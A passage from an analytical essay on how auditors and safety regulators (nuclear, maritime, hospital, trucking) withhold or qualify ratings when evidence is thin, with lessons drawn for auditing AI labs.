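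The standards do not specify a detection probability for either level, but a clean review is clearly weaker evidence than a clean audit. Readers therefore need to know which one the auditor performed, and they may not be able to tell from the wording alone.

*Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) reports an experiment in which some participants read a limited assurance report and others read a reasonable assurance report. Some versions included statements contrasting the evidence and confidence behind the two levels. Without those statements, participants could not tell the levels apart. When the statements appeared only in the limited assurance report, where the rules at the time required them, only participants who knew more about assurance saw the difference. When both reports included the statements, less informed participants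 saw it too.

Readers who could see that one report was stronger may still have relied on either report too much or too little, since judging how far to rely on a report is harder. But the result suggests that a careful phrase such as "nothing came to our attention" is not enough. An AI auditor who has tested a model for three weeks through its public interface should also state what a fuller audit would have included. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, for example, would give readers a scale for comparison.

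Standard-setters have disagreed about whether auditors should offer limited assurance on a company's internal controls. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard from the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, barred practitioners from accepting such reviews. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board permits them, but under its guidance, AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the auditor should first consider whether the intended readers will understand the limits of the work. A lab's board may well understand those limits when it reads a detailed report, but Low and Boo's results give little reason to expect the same of people who see a one-line rating repeated by insurers and journalists.

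### Controls that nobody needed to use

The closest precedent for an AI lab with little activity is the audit of companies that run software or store data for other businesses. Their customers often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows guidance from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

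Some controls are never used during the period an audit covers. The AICPA's guide has a separate heading for controls that "did not need to operate," according to the table of contents listed by World of Books. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) is an example of how auditors handle such controls. CBIZ CPAs audited minware, which sells software that measures programmers' productivity, for the year to September 2025 and tested three controls on its response to security incidents.

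| Control | What the auditors inspected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know where to report a suspected incident | The response plan and policy | No exceptions |
| Staff record, assess and follow up each reported incident | The plan, the policy and the list of incidents | Did not operate, because no incidents occurred |
| The company tests its response every year | A tabletop exercise | No exceptions |

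In the second row, the auditors could read the procedure but had no incident to compare it with, so they recorded that the control did not operate and gave the reason. The exercise in the third row provides some evidence about the team. But the auditors' stated purpose was to verify that minware had held the exercise, and a team can do badly in one.

The imaginary lab that had a written plan, a rota and no incidents would get a similar entry. Its auditor could assess the plan and the rota but would record the handling of incidents as untested, with the reason. The auditor would be withholding a rating for performance, which need not affect the score for design. This differs from a disclaimer because nobody kept evidence from the auditor. British guidance seems to distinguish low activity from limited testing in the same way. According to Grant Thornton's *AAF 01/20 is live*, an unqualified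 opinion may include a control marked as not applicable, whereas limited testing can lead to a qualified opinion.

The auditor still needs evidence that nothing happened. minware's auditors also found that no employee had left during the year, so they could not test whether the company removes leavers' access to its systems. Payroll records would normally reveal a leaver even if the company had forgotten to remove the person's access. A list of incidents is weaker evidence because it depends on the company's own monitoring. minware's auditors inspected the company's threat detection system and noted no exceptions, but they do not report testing whether it would catch a planted intrusion.

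Low activity also weakens the evidence for controls that did operate. During the year, minware hired one person, and the auditors checked that person's paperwork and recorded "no exceptions". They would have recorded the same result after checking a hundred hires and finding no problems. If a company mishandled one hire in five, checking a single hire would have only a 20% chance of revealing it. A report should therefore give the number of events the auditor examined, even when the control passed.

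The auditors are less specific in their overall opinion than in the detailed tables. At least four of minware's controls did not operate during the year. In the opinion letter, the auditors mention that some controls did not operate, but they name only the criterion on disposing of equipment. They don't explain why they left out incident response, but it was probably because the exercise gave them other evidence about it. They then conclude that the controls in minware's description operated effectively throughout the period. A reader who stops there would assume that the incident-handling control had worked, which is the same conclusion a favourable default would have produced.

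The public may never see the detailed tables. The AUASB expects public reports on controls to use a short form, because detailed results can reveal commercial secrets or weaken security. AI labs could make the same argument, with some justification. But the short public version should still include "not tested, because no incidents occurred", since that gives an attacker very little help.

### Applying the rules to AI safety

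These rules may suit accounts better than AI safety because AI safety, unlike accounting, has no settled criteria for what counts as adequate work at a lab. But auditors already give assurance on subjects much less settled than accounts. The AUASB's guidance covers controls over any of an organisation's activities, including emissions reporting and ethical conduct. The auditor and the client can develop criteria for a single engagement, as long as the intended users, or someone entitled to act for them, acknowledge that the criteria are sufficient for the users' purposes.

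That condition is easier to meet when the users are a few business customers than when they include everyone a frontier AI system might harm. A regulator could act on the public's behalf, but if nobody does, the company may end up deciding what it is tested on. In a SOC 2 report, for instance, the company chooses which of the AICPA's criteria apply and states the controls it uses to meet them. The auditor assesses whether those controls are suitable, but the company still has much influence over what the auditor examines.

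Materiality is also harder to judge in AI safety. Accountants can add up errors in pounds, but a weak filter and a missing log have no common unit. A single fault can matter more than everything else the auditor examined. The IAASB's rules allow for something similar in accounts, and its model reports include a disclaimer of opinion for missing evidence about a single element. An AI auditor could likewise ask whether an unexamined part, such as an internal agent with access to the model weights, could overturn the conclusion about the whole.

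The objection is most convincing on how much evidence is enough. Accountants have long experience of which procedures find errors, whereas AI auditors often missed the planted faults in the experiments. An AI auditor may also have good evidence about each safeguard but not know whether they would all fail together. The IAASB requires financial auditors to disclaim an opinion if they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot judge their combined effect. The IAASB expects this to be extremely rare in accounts, but it could be common in AI safety.

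AI auditors who followed the rule might therefore have to disclaim an opinion on whether a lab's safety work is adequate overall. They could still give reasonable assurance on narrower questions, such as whether the lab followed its own release policy for a particular model.

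## How safety regulators withhold a rating by judgement

Financial auditors choose from a short list of opinions, each with its own conditions. Safety regulators more often award grades, and someone has to decide when there is too little evidence to give one. For about two decades the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, left this decision to its managers. In April 2000 it switched to a system in which a plant gets the best result unless inspectors or operating data reveal a significant problem.

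### Grading plants after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The reforms that followed included the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), under which NRC staff regularly graded every company licensed to run or build a power reactor. Barth (1984), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent copies of the programme's 1982 rules and one of its early reports to another lawyer in a licensing case.

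The rules divided a plant's work into functional areas. An operating reactor had nine, including plant operations, maintenance, refuelling, fire protection and security. A reactor under construction had a different list, which included foundations, piping and electrical supply. For each area, a board of NRC managers chose one of three categories.

| Category | Performance | Management and resources | NRC's response |
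|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Managers pursue safety aggressively, and resources are ample and well used | May reduce its attention |
| 2 | Satisfactory | Managers are visibly involved, and resources are adequate | Keeps its attention at normal levels |
| 3 | Minimally satisfactory | Weaknesses are evident, and resources seem strained or poorly used | Increases its attention |

Even Category 3 was a passing grade. Category 1 required positive evidence of good management, because only one of the board's seven criteria, enforcement history, was mainly about violations. The other six were management's involvement in quality, its approach to technical problems, its responsiveness to the NRC, its reporting of events, staffing, and training.

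For each criterion, the rules described what a company in each category would look like. A Category 1 company showed consistent evidence of planning ahead, carried out complete and timely audits of its own work, and filled key vacancies as a priority. A Category 2 company usually did these things, and a Category 3 company seldom did. A company with a clean enforcement record could therefore miss Category 1 if inspectors had seen no sign of thorough audits or ample staff. A company with a few violations could still be in Category 1 if major ones were rare and it corrected them promptly.

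The early report covers three plants owned by Carolina Power and Light, from July 1980 to the end of 1981. The board gave 39 ratings: one Category 1 (the top grade), 28 Category 2 and ten Category 3. At the Brunswick plant, it saw no significant weakness in the testing of safety equipment. Inspectors had recorded one violation in that area, a faulty procedure for a leak test, and a separate inspection had found none. The board rated the area Category 2. Under a rule that started from full marks and deducted only for serious faults, it would probably have received Category 1.

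### When the board gave no grade

Under the rules, if there was little or no information about one attribute of a company, such as the quality of its audits, a decision on it "should not be forced." The board could still rate the area on the other attributes. It could also leave a whole area unrated if the company had done too little in it or the NRC had observed too little. If the board left out an area that applied to the plant, it was supposed to give the reasons in its report.

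The rules set no minimum number of inspections or events, so the managers had to judge whether they had enough evidence to give a rating. Gaps were likely, because the NRC did not want its staff to carry out inspections just to assess the listed attributes and expected inspectors to observe most of them during their ordinary work. To prepare a rating, staff compiled the number and type of inspections in each area, so the board at least knew how much evidence it had.

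The board followed this rule for refuelling at Brunswick. The summary lists the area as "not evaluated", explaining only that nobody inspected it. The board had put eight of the plant's 13 other areas in Category 3, including operations and maintenance, so refuelling might well have been poor too, and the board could easily have guessed a grade. By withholding one, it avoided presenting a prediction as an observation. But readers cannot tell from this explanation whether the NRC missed refuelling work during those 18 months or there was none to inspect.

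The same problem affected the marks the NRC used when it compiled ratings from many reports. According to the NRC's *Historical Data Summary of the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, published in February 1992, an "N" meant either that there was no meaningful data or that the area was not appropriate for that round of assessment. Readers could not tell from an N alone whether inspectors had neglected the area or had nothing to inspect. An "X" meant that the board had withheld the rating for any other reason, which the NRC gave in a footnote and explained in the plant's report.

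The 1992 summary shows that in July 1985 Grand Gulf 2, a reactor under construction in Mississippi, received an N in eight of ten areas, including foundations, piping and electrical equipment. The two rated areas, quality assurance and licensing, were both in Category 3, the worst possible rating. An average of the available ratings would therefore be 3, but it would cover only a fifth of the areas and leave out the quality of the concrete and the pipes.

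Operating plants also received Ns. The FitzPatrick plant in New York had an N for outages, the planned shutdowns for refuelling and major maintenance, in two of its seven reports between 1981 and 1988. Plants do not refuel every year, so there may have been little outage work to rate in those periods, but the N alone does not confirm this.

### How broad areas removed the gaps

The 1992 summary also lists the latest ratings for 75 operating plants or groups of reactors in seven areas each, and none of the 525 entries is an N. Better inspection may be part of the reason, but the NRC had also changed the areas in 1988. It merged maintenance with equipment testing and stopped rating outages and fire protection separately. Inspectors will almost always have seen something in a broad area, even if they haven't seen some of the work it includes.

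In 1993 the NRC went further and reduced the seven areas to four, according to its *Implementing the Revised Systematic Assessment of Licencee Performance (SALP) Program* (1993). One of them, plant support, combined radiation controls, emergency preparedness, security, chemistry and fire protection. A board with good evidence on the first four parts and none on fire protection could have put the whole area in Category 1, without an N to show readers that evidence was missing. Merging areas can therefore remove blank scores from a rating scheme without adding any evidence. A scheme could prevent this by listing the parts of each broad area that inspectors examined.

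### Why the NRC abandoned the grades

King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, recalls that critics saw SALP as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. King, the NRC's chief operating official, argues for changing the system that replaced SALP, and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate SALP's faults.

In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) explains how the subjectivity arose. Each assessment covered broad areas over 18 to 24 months, which produced so much material that NRC staff could pick a handful of examples to support whatever they already thought of a plant. The plant's owner could dismiss the older examples as out of date.

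Under the 1993 revision, boards were to emphasise the last six months of each period. This made the grades more current but left less evidence behind them, because good or bad work during a shutdown a year earlier would count for less. The rule for missing evidence was also subjective, so two boards with the same three inspection reports could reasonably disagree about whether to rate an area without either breaking the rules.

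The positive evidence required for Category 1 was also hard to measure. Inspectors can count violations and unplanned shutdowns, but they need judgement to decide whether managers are aggressive about safety. When the NRC moved to more objective measures, it gave up some of SALP's ability to distinguish a well-run plant from one where nothing had gone wrong.

### A default in the plant's favour

The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, assesses plants in seven "cornerstones" of safety. These include preventing events that challenge a plant's safety systems, preparing for emergencies and protecting the plant from sabotage. For each cornerstone, the NRC relies on its inspectors' findings and on performance indicators, figures the companies report themselves. It gives each finding and indicator a colour to show its significance, from green for the least serious through white and yellow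 to red.

Every quarter the NRC uses these colours to place each reactor in one of five columns. A reactor with only green results goes in the first column and receives just the standard inspections, known as the baseline. Reactors with worse results receive extra inspections. Lochbaum counted 21 reactors outside the first column in January 2014.

A plant with no findings is therefore in the best column by default. Its managers don't have to show the ample resources or aggressive attention that SALP required for Category 1. One defence of this default is that the best column means less than Category 1 did. According to the NRC's manual for these inspections, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), acceptable results indicate that the plant adequately protects the public, not that it is excellent. An inspector needs less evidence to support a claim of adequate protection than a claim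 of excellence.

People may still read the best column as a mark of excellence. Lochbaum writes that the Davis-Besse plant had only green results in the quarter when it shut down with a hole in its reactor lid, and that these results led the NRC to believe it was the top performer in the Midwest. He still considers the new process better than SALP because it looks at 24 separate measures every three months instead of a few broad areas every 18 to 24 months.

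### What makes the default defensible

A favourable default rating is reasonable only if someone has inspected the plant. The NRC therefore sets a minimum number of samples, such as places or activities to check, for each inspection procedure. Inspectors must normally reach that minimum at every plant before recording the procedure as complete. SALP had no such minimum. If nobody inspected a plant's refuelling, the plant would have received no grade under SALP, but the current rules require the NRC to arrange the inspection.

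If the plant offers nothing suitable to inspect, the inspector may complete fewer samples, or none. A manager has to approve the reduction, and the inspector records the reason in the NRC's administrative tracking system. This rule is sensible when activity is low, because it stops inspectors from checking something trivial just to meet a quota. But the recorded reason does not change the plant's colour, so someone who looks only at the colour would not learn that the inspector had nothing to check, whereas an N at least showed that something was missing.

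The NRC can still describe a year's baseline programme as complete if each regional office has left no more than three procedures unfinished, with no more than one at any plant. Inspectors must then finish the missed work in the first quarter of the following year. They can postpone inspections only at plants in the best column, and cannot postpone those tied to a refuelling shutdown, because the next opportunity could be a long way off. An inspection delayed by the plant's own schedule does not count as unfinished, but inspectors should do it as soon as the plant has done the activity.

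Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, also help support the default. They and visiting colleagues must spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the staff cannot easily predict. This makes it harder for staff to behave well only when they expect an inspector.

The NRC also withholds some performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation. Under the industry guideline that the NRC endorses, this indicator is given no value if the reactor ran for fewer than 2,400 hours over the past four quarters. Without that rule, a single scram in 500 hours would produce a high rate of 14, while a reactor that had barely run could score a perfect zero.

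These safeguards have limits. The NRC acknowledges in the manual that inspectors see "only small samples" of what a plant does. Inspectors concentrate on the equipment and activities that could cause the most harm, which makes them more likely to catch a dangerous fault than if they sampled at random. But they cannot use the rule of three to generalise from a clean result, because a plant may look after its most important equipment better than the rest.

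Under the manual, the NRC also gives plants credit for inspections by others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises voluntary reviews of nuclear plants by experts from other countries. To encourage plants to take part, the NRC makes a one-time cut of 25% or 50% to some of its own inspections that cover the same subjects. The review reports usually leave an area blank if the team had nothing to say about it, so a blank can mean that the team found nothing or that it never looked.

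NRC staff cannot watch the team at work. They can consult its plan and talk to its leader, but the manual also lets them give credit for an area where the team reported nothing if the team or the plant's owner tells them it was examined. The owner benefits from the credit, so its word is weak evidence. A short list of what the team examined would show whether it covered the area.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

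The NRC has recently lowered the minimum effort required for the favourable default. In July 2025 it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples instead of a number between the minimum and maximum. It then revised the programme under a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear power and an executive order from President Trump. The commissioners approved the revision in March 2026, and the new manual took effect in July.

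King's paper puts the previous baseline at 2,012 hours of inspection a year for a typical site with two reactors, down from 2,165 when the system began in 2000. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* gives the proposed total as 1,245 hours. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the combined reduction, including changes to security inspections, at 38%. Security inspections face a larger cut and will use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

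The revision reduces samples as well as hours. For example:

| Inspection | Before | Staff's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | 16 to 24 samples | 12 to 20 samples |
| Operators' training and tests | Existing number of samples | Half as many |
| Upkeep of emergency plans | Every year | Every two years |
| Engineering | Average of 280 hours a year | 175 hours a year |

The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records their decision to hold the 175-hour inspection every three years, which averages 58 hours a year, or about a fifth of the previous effort. But they kept a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to merge into other work. The team will be smaller and will visit every three years instead of every two.

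A rough calculation shows how much the number of fire areas inspected could matter. Suppose a tenth of a plant's fire areas have a fault, and inspectors choose areas at random and recognise every fault they see. They have an 88% chance of finding at least one fault if they check 20 areas, and a 72% chance if they check 12. If the initial probability that the plant had this many faults was 30%, a clean result would lower it to about 5% after checking 20 areas, or 11% after checking 12. Inspectors don't choose at random, and a good choice of areas could partly make up for checking fewer. But the plant would get the same green result after either inspection.

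King's main argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that the NRC classes as precursors to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Scrams since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the system's first five years. These figures are fairly convincing because a scram is hard to overlook, even with few inspectors. They support cutting inspection hours, though King concedes that they cannot show exactly how many hours a plant needs.

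The case for cutting particular inspections is weaker, because it relies partly on clean results. The staff looked closely at procedures that had produced few or no significant findings, and for operator training, they cited the lack of recorded problems as a reason to inspect less. But a count of findings can't show whether a procedure missed faults or had none to find. The staff also considered the risk in each area and surveyed inspectors, which should help distinguish the two cases. King accepts that inspections have value even when they find nothing.

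In King's data, the number of findings closely follows inspection effort. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again from 2021 to 2024 as inspections recovered. The low count in 2020 therefore doesn't show that plants were at their safest during the pandemic. Findings revealed by equipment failures or effects on a plant's operation changed much less than those that inspectors had to look for. This is one reason King relied more on accident precursors and scrams than on green findings.

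The NRC has also changed the threshold for recording findings, which will make it harder to use them to judge the new programme. At least one member of staff formally objected. Companies must still correct the problems inspectors point out, whether or not those problems go into a report. But if the number of green findings drops in 2027, the cause could be safer plants, fewer inspection hours or the new threshold.

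Critics have raised broader objections. The CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC staff member who said that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where self-inspections overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its current reforms.

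NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the changes "right-size" the programme and let the agency and industry focus on what matters most. The commissioners have ordered a later review of the cumulative effects, and say they could adjust inspections again if they observe a significant decline in safety. Counts of scrams and accidents would still reveal some kinds of decline. But a slow decline in maintenance or engineering may not show up in those counts for years, and inspectors will now have fewer chances to notice it.

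### Withholding a rating in other fields

The IAEA also checks that countries are not secretly making material for nuclear weapons, and what it concludes depends on the access it has. Most countries have an agreement to declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors verify it. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The agency developed the protocol in the 1990s, after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared sites were under inspection.

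If a country has the basic agreement but no protocol, the agency normally concludes at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. With the protocol in force, the agency can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but only after its own evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The narrower conclusion means that inspectors could not search widely enough to say more, not that they are accusing the country of anything.

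A green result from the NRC looks the same however much the inspectors examined, whereas the IAEA adjusts its conclusion to how much access its inspectors had. An auditor who has examined only the AI models a lab chose to disclose could likewise report a conclusion about those models and none about others that might exist.

England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, sometimes marks a service "inspected but not rated". For years it did this for the effectiveness of hospital outpatient clinics, because it was not confident that its inspectors could collect enough evidence for a grade. Inspectors still visited the clinics and described what they saw, without giving a grade that those facts could not support. Patients can see from the label that an inspection took place, which they could not learn from an N or a blank.

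Ofsted, which inspects childcare as well as schools, sometimes inspects childminders who have no children in their care. An inspector can check the home and ask the childminder about safeguarding, but cannot watch the childminder look after or teach anyone. In these cases, Ofsted has generally reported whether the childminder meets the registration requirements and given no grade for quality. The childminder can therefore stay in business without being rated "good" for care that nobody observed, or marked down for having no children to look after.

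These regulators withhold ratings for different reasons, and the gap takes a different remedy in each case.

| Reason | Example | What the regulator reports | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activity | A childminder with no children | Whether the childminder meets the requirements | A visit once children attend |
| No inspection | Refuelling at Brunswick | Not evaluated, because nobody inspected it | An inspection of the next refuelling |
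| Too little evidence from an inspection | Hospital outpatient clinics | Inspected but not rated | Better ways to measure effectiveness |
| Insufficient access | A country without the additional protocol | A conclusion about declared material only | The country's consent to wider access |

The organisation under inspection controls the remedy only in the last row. Withholding the broader conclusion gives a country some reason to accept the protocol, and this pressure is fair because the country can respond to it. The same pressure on a childminder would be pointless, since she can't produce children for the inspector's visit. At Brunswick, the pressure would have fallen on the wrong party, because the NRC decided which areas to inspect.

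## Minimum numbers: rules that withhold a score from small samples

Under SALP, NRC managers decided case by case whether they had seen enough to grade a plant. Other regulators set a minimum amount of data in advance and give no score below it. Two officials with the same records should then agree on whether to give a score, but that decision still depends on what the regulator counts and how high it sets the minimum.

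### Ships in European ports

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which is responsible for the ship's safety. Some flag states check their ships poorly, so countries also inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates these inspections for maritime authorities in Europe and Canada. Inspectors record any deficiencies and detain the ship if the deficiencies are serious enough. According to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), 60% of the 16,474 inspections in 2025 found deficiencies and about 4% led to detention.

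Each year the Memorandum uses the last three years of detentions to put flags on a White, Grey or Black List. The current lists, in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in the three years to appear on any list, a minimum that the European Commission (2010) also wrote into EU law.

The formula in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) compares a flag's detentions with the number expected if inspectors detained its ships at 7% of inspections. To be white, the flag needs fewer detentions than

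Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections and p is 0.07, so Np is the expected number of detentions. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by chance. The multiplier 1.645 sets the certainty at 95%, and the 0.5 corrects for using a smooth curve to describe whole numbers of detentions. The limit for the Black List uses the same formula with plus signs, and a flag with more detentions than that limit goes on the Black List.

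The table applies the formula to flags with no detentions.

| Inspections, all without a detention | Expected detentions at 7% | Limit for the White List | Chance of this record if the true rate is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1 | −0.70 | 11.3% |
| 43 | 3.0 | −0.24 | 4.4% |
| 49 | 3.4 | −0.01 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 2.7% |

A flag with the minimum of 30 inspections can get the worst rating but not the best. Six detentions would put it on the Black List, but even with none it is grey, because the formula requires fewer than −0.70 detentions for it to be white. A flag with no detentions needs 50 inspections to become white.

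The formula is also a little stricter than 95% certainty requires, because the smooth curve fits poorly when the expected numbers are small. An exact calculation shows that 42 inspections without a detention are enough, close to the 43 from the rule of three.

### Two flags that the formula would make grey

The published White List includes flags that the formula would put on the Grey List. Poland is on it with 43 inspections and Canada with 35, and neither had any detentions. The Memorandum also gives each flag an "excess factor", which is below zero for white flags and between zero and one for grey ones. Poland's is 0.04 and Canada's is 0.09, so this measure would also put them on the Grey List.

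The Paris MoU prints a limit of 0 for both countries, although the formula gives a negative number. The Paris MoU may therefore treat any flag with at least 30 inspections and no detentions as having met the limit. Every flag on the Grey List has had at least one detention, which fits this explanation.

The Memorandum also rates the organisations that certify ships on behalf of flag states, and two of these seem to have benefited in the same way. An organisation needs at least 60 inspections to be rated. The formula uses a rate of 2% because it counts only detentions for which the organisation was partly responsible. Under this formula, an organisation would need 180 inspections without such a detention to get the top rating, but the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping got it with 146 and Intermaritime Certification Services with 78.

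An organisation with a true detention rate of 2% would have about a 21% chance of having no detentions in 78 inspections. At a true rate of 7%, the chance of matching Canada's record is 8%. Both may deserve their ratings, but the evidence falls short of 95% certainty, especially for Intermaritime. If a clean record at the minimum number of inspections is enough for the top rating, that minimum has to be large enough to justify the rating by itself, and neither 30 nor 60 is large enough.

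### What a white flag means

The Paris MoU describes white flags as significantly better than average, but it judges detention rates against a yardstick of 7%, and the average rate over the three years was about 4%. A flag with a worse-than-average rate can therefore still be white if it has enough inspections to show that its rate is below 7%.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
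|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Lithuania | 107 | 3 | 2.8% | Grey |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |

India's detention rate is less than half of Panama's, but one detention in 45 inspections is consistent with a true rate well above 7%. A flag with a true rate of 4% would have only a 13% chance of reaching the White List on 50 inspections, because it would need to have no detentions, but its chance would be over 99% on 1,000 inspections.

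The lists thus combine how well a flag's ships perform with how much inspection data the Memorandum has on them. This is reasonable for deciding which ships to inspect, but a charterer who takes "white" to mean "better than grey" would choose Panama over Lithuania for the wrong reason. The Memorandum also prints the number of inspections and detentions beside each flag, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake.

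The Paris MoU leaves flags with fewer than 30 inspections off its lists. It names 21 such flags that had no detentions and gives the number of inspections for each, from one for Australia to 26 for Kuwait. This is a good way to withhold a rating because readers learn why a flag has no rating and how close it came to the minimum.

Ships can qualify as low-risk, and so be inspected less often, only if their flag is on the White List and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Kuwait has been audited, but its ships cannot qualify because it is unlisted, just as they could not if it were on the Grey List. Four more successful inspections would apparently have put Kuwait on the White List with Canada, although they would have lowered the chance of such a record at a 7% rate only from 15% to 11%.

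EU legislators have asked member states to review whether the lists are fair to flags with small fleets, and the Memorandum plans new methods for both flags and certifying organisations from July 2027. Under the new method in Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, an organisation will be rated high if its detention rate is below the overall average, low if it is at least twice the average, and medium if it is in between.

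These categories are easier to understand, but they could be erratic for small organisations. In 2025 the average detention rate was 0.43%. At that rate, an organisation with 60 inspections would have a 77% chance of no detentions, which would earn it a high rating. A single detention would give it a rate of 1.7%, almost four times the average, and a low rating, so it could never be rated medium. The Memorandum could avoid this with a much larger minimum or a margin for chance like the one in the present formula.

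### Infections in small hospitals

US hospitals report certain infections that patients catch during treatment, such as bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins. The CDC, the national public health agency, divides each hospital's count by the number predicted from national data for a hospital of its kind with similar patients. A ratio above 1 means the hospital reported more infections than predicted.

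Hospitals get no ratio of observed to predicted infections if the predicted number is less than one. A small hospital with 0.8 predicted infections and none observed would otherwise have a ratio of 0, the best possible. But an average hospital of that size would have a 45% chance of no infections in any given period merely because it treated few patients at risk, if infections occur independently.

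A minimum of one predicted infection is still low. An average hospital that just reaches it has a 37% chance of recording no infections, and that result is also compatible with a true rate three times the predicted one. The CDC publishes confidence intervals with its ratios, and readers need them most for hospitals this close to the minimum. A hospital with no infections would need about three predicted infections to show with 95% confidence that it is better than average. At 0.4 predicted infections a year, a hospital would take two and a half years to get a ratio and seven and a half to reach three.

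The minimum can also conceal bad results. If the hospital with 0.8 predicted infections had four, it would still get no ratio, although an average hospital would have less than a 1% chance of that many. Low exposure makes a cluster of infections more alarming, even though it makes a zero uninformative. A scheme could therefore require a minimum before giving a favourable score and still act on clear evidence of harm below that minimum.

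Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also sets a minimum number of measures for its overall hospital star ratings. To get a rating, a hospital must have at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety of care. Most safety measures are infection ratios, so a small hospital can easily have too few of them to get a safety score.

Such a hospital can still get stars from its mortality, readmission and patient experience results. Medicare then spreads the weight of the missing safety group, normally 22% of the total, across the other groups, which in effect gives the hospital the average of its other scores for safety. The minimum ensures that the rating covers several subjects, but patients who see only the stars cannot tell that it leaves out infections.

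### Truck companies without a score

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can rate a truck or bus company satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory after an investigation. Most companies have never been rated this way and are called "unrated". They can operate legally, but a customer who treats "unrated" as approval is reading the label more favourably than the agency intended.

The agency also uses roadside inspections and crashes to rank companies in several categories, such as vehicle maintenance and drivers' working hours. A company needs a minimum amount of data to be ranked, which in most categories has been three or five relevant inspections. Because the agency uses the rankings to choose companies for further attention, it also gives no rank to many companies whose recent inspections found no violations. A missing rank can therefore mean a good record or hardly any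 record.

Three inspections give little information about a trucking company. If its trucks would fail 20% of inspections, it still has a 51% chance of passing three in a row. This variability also makes rankings unstable, and small companies complained that one bad inspection could determine their rank. In 2015 Congress removed freight companies' rankings from public view and ordered a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government.

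The National Academies' 2017 report found the approach generally sound but criticised the quality of the data and how the agency had improvised some parts of the scoring. It recommended a statistical model that treats safety as a hidden quality and estimates it from all of a company's violations. The model also shows how uncertain each estimate is, which is a better basis for deciding when there is enough data.

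A much simpler model shows how this could reduce the need for a cut-off. Suppose 20% of all inspections find a serious violation, and the model gives this average the weight of 20 inspections. A company that passes three inspections would have an estimated rate of 4 in 23, or 17%, while one that passes 100 would have 4 in 120, or 3%. A company with few inspections therefore scores close to the average, and its score improves as it passes more. But a buyer who saw only the 17% would not know that it was based mostly on other companies' data, so the score would need a range beside it.

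The agency tested the recommended model and decided in 2023 not to adopt it, partly because companies would find it hard to understand. A minimum number has an advantage here, because a haulier can easily tell whether it has reached five but cannot easily check a statistical model that has lowered its score.

### Countries that stop flying and groups below 2%

The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards and lists the results by country. It removes a country from the list if, for years, the country's airlines have neither flown to the United States nor sold seats on US airlines' flights there under shared flight numbers. If one of those airlines later wants to start flights, the agency has to assess the country again.

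Removing countries for inactivity prevents old ratings from staying in force unchecked, as Ofsted's outstanding grades did. The removal is not a penalty, and a country with no flights loses little by it. But anyone who finds a country missing from the list needs to know whether the agency removed it for inactivity or never assessed it.

New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools let an auditor omit the impact ratio for any racial, ethnic or sex category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules also require ratios for combinations of these categories, such as Native American women, which means many categories can fall below that threshold.

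The 2% threshold is based on a group's share of applicants, but the reliability of its impact ratio depends on the number of people in it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 could be left out. If the tool selected 10% of that group and 20% of the most-selected group, the impact ratio would be 0.5, and the shortfall of 190 people would be far too large to blame on chance. In an audit of 400 applicants, a group of eight would have to be included, although selecting one more person would raise its selection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

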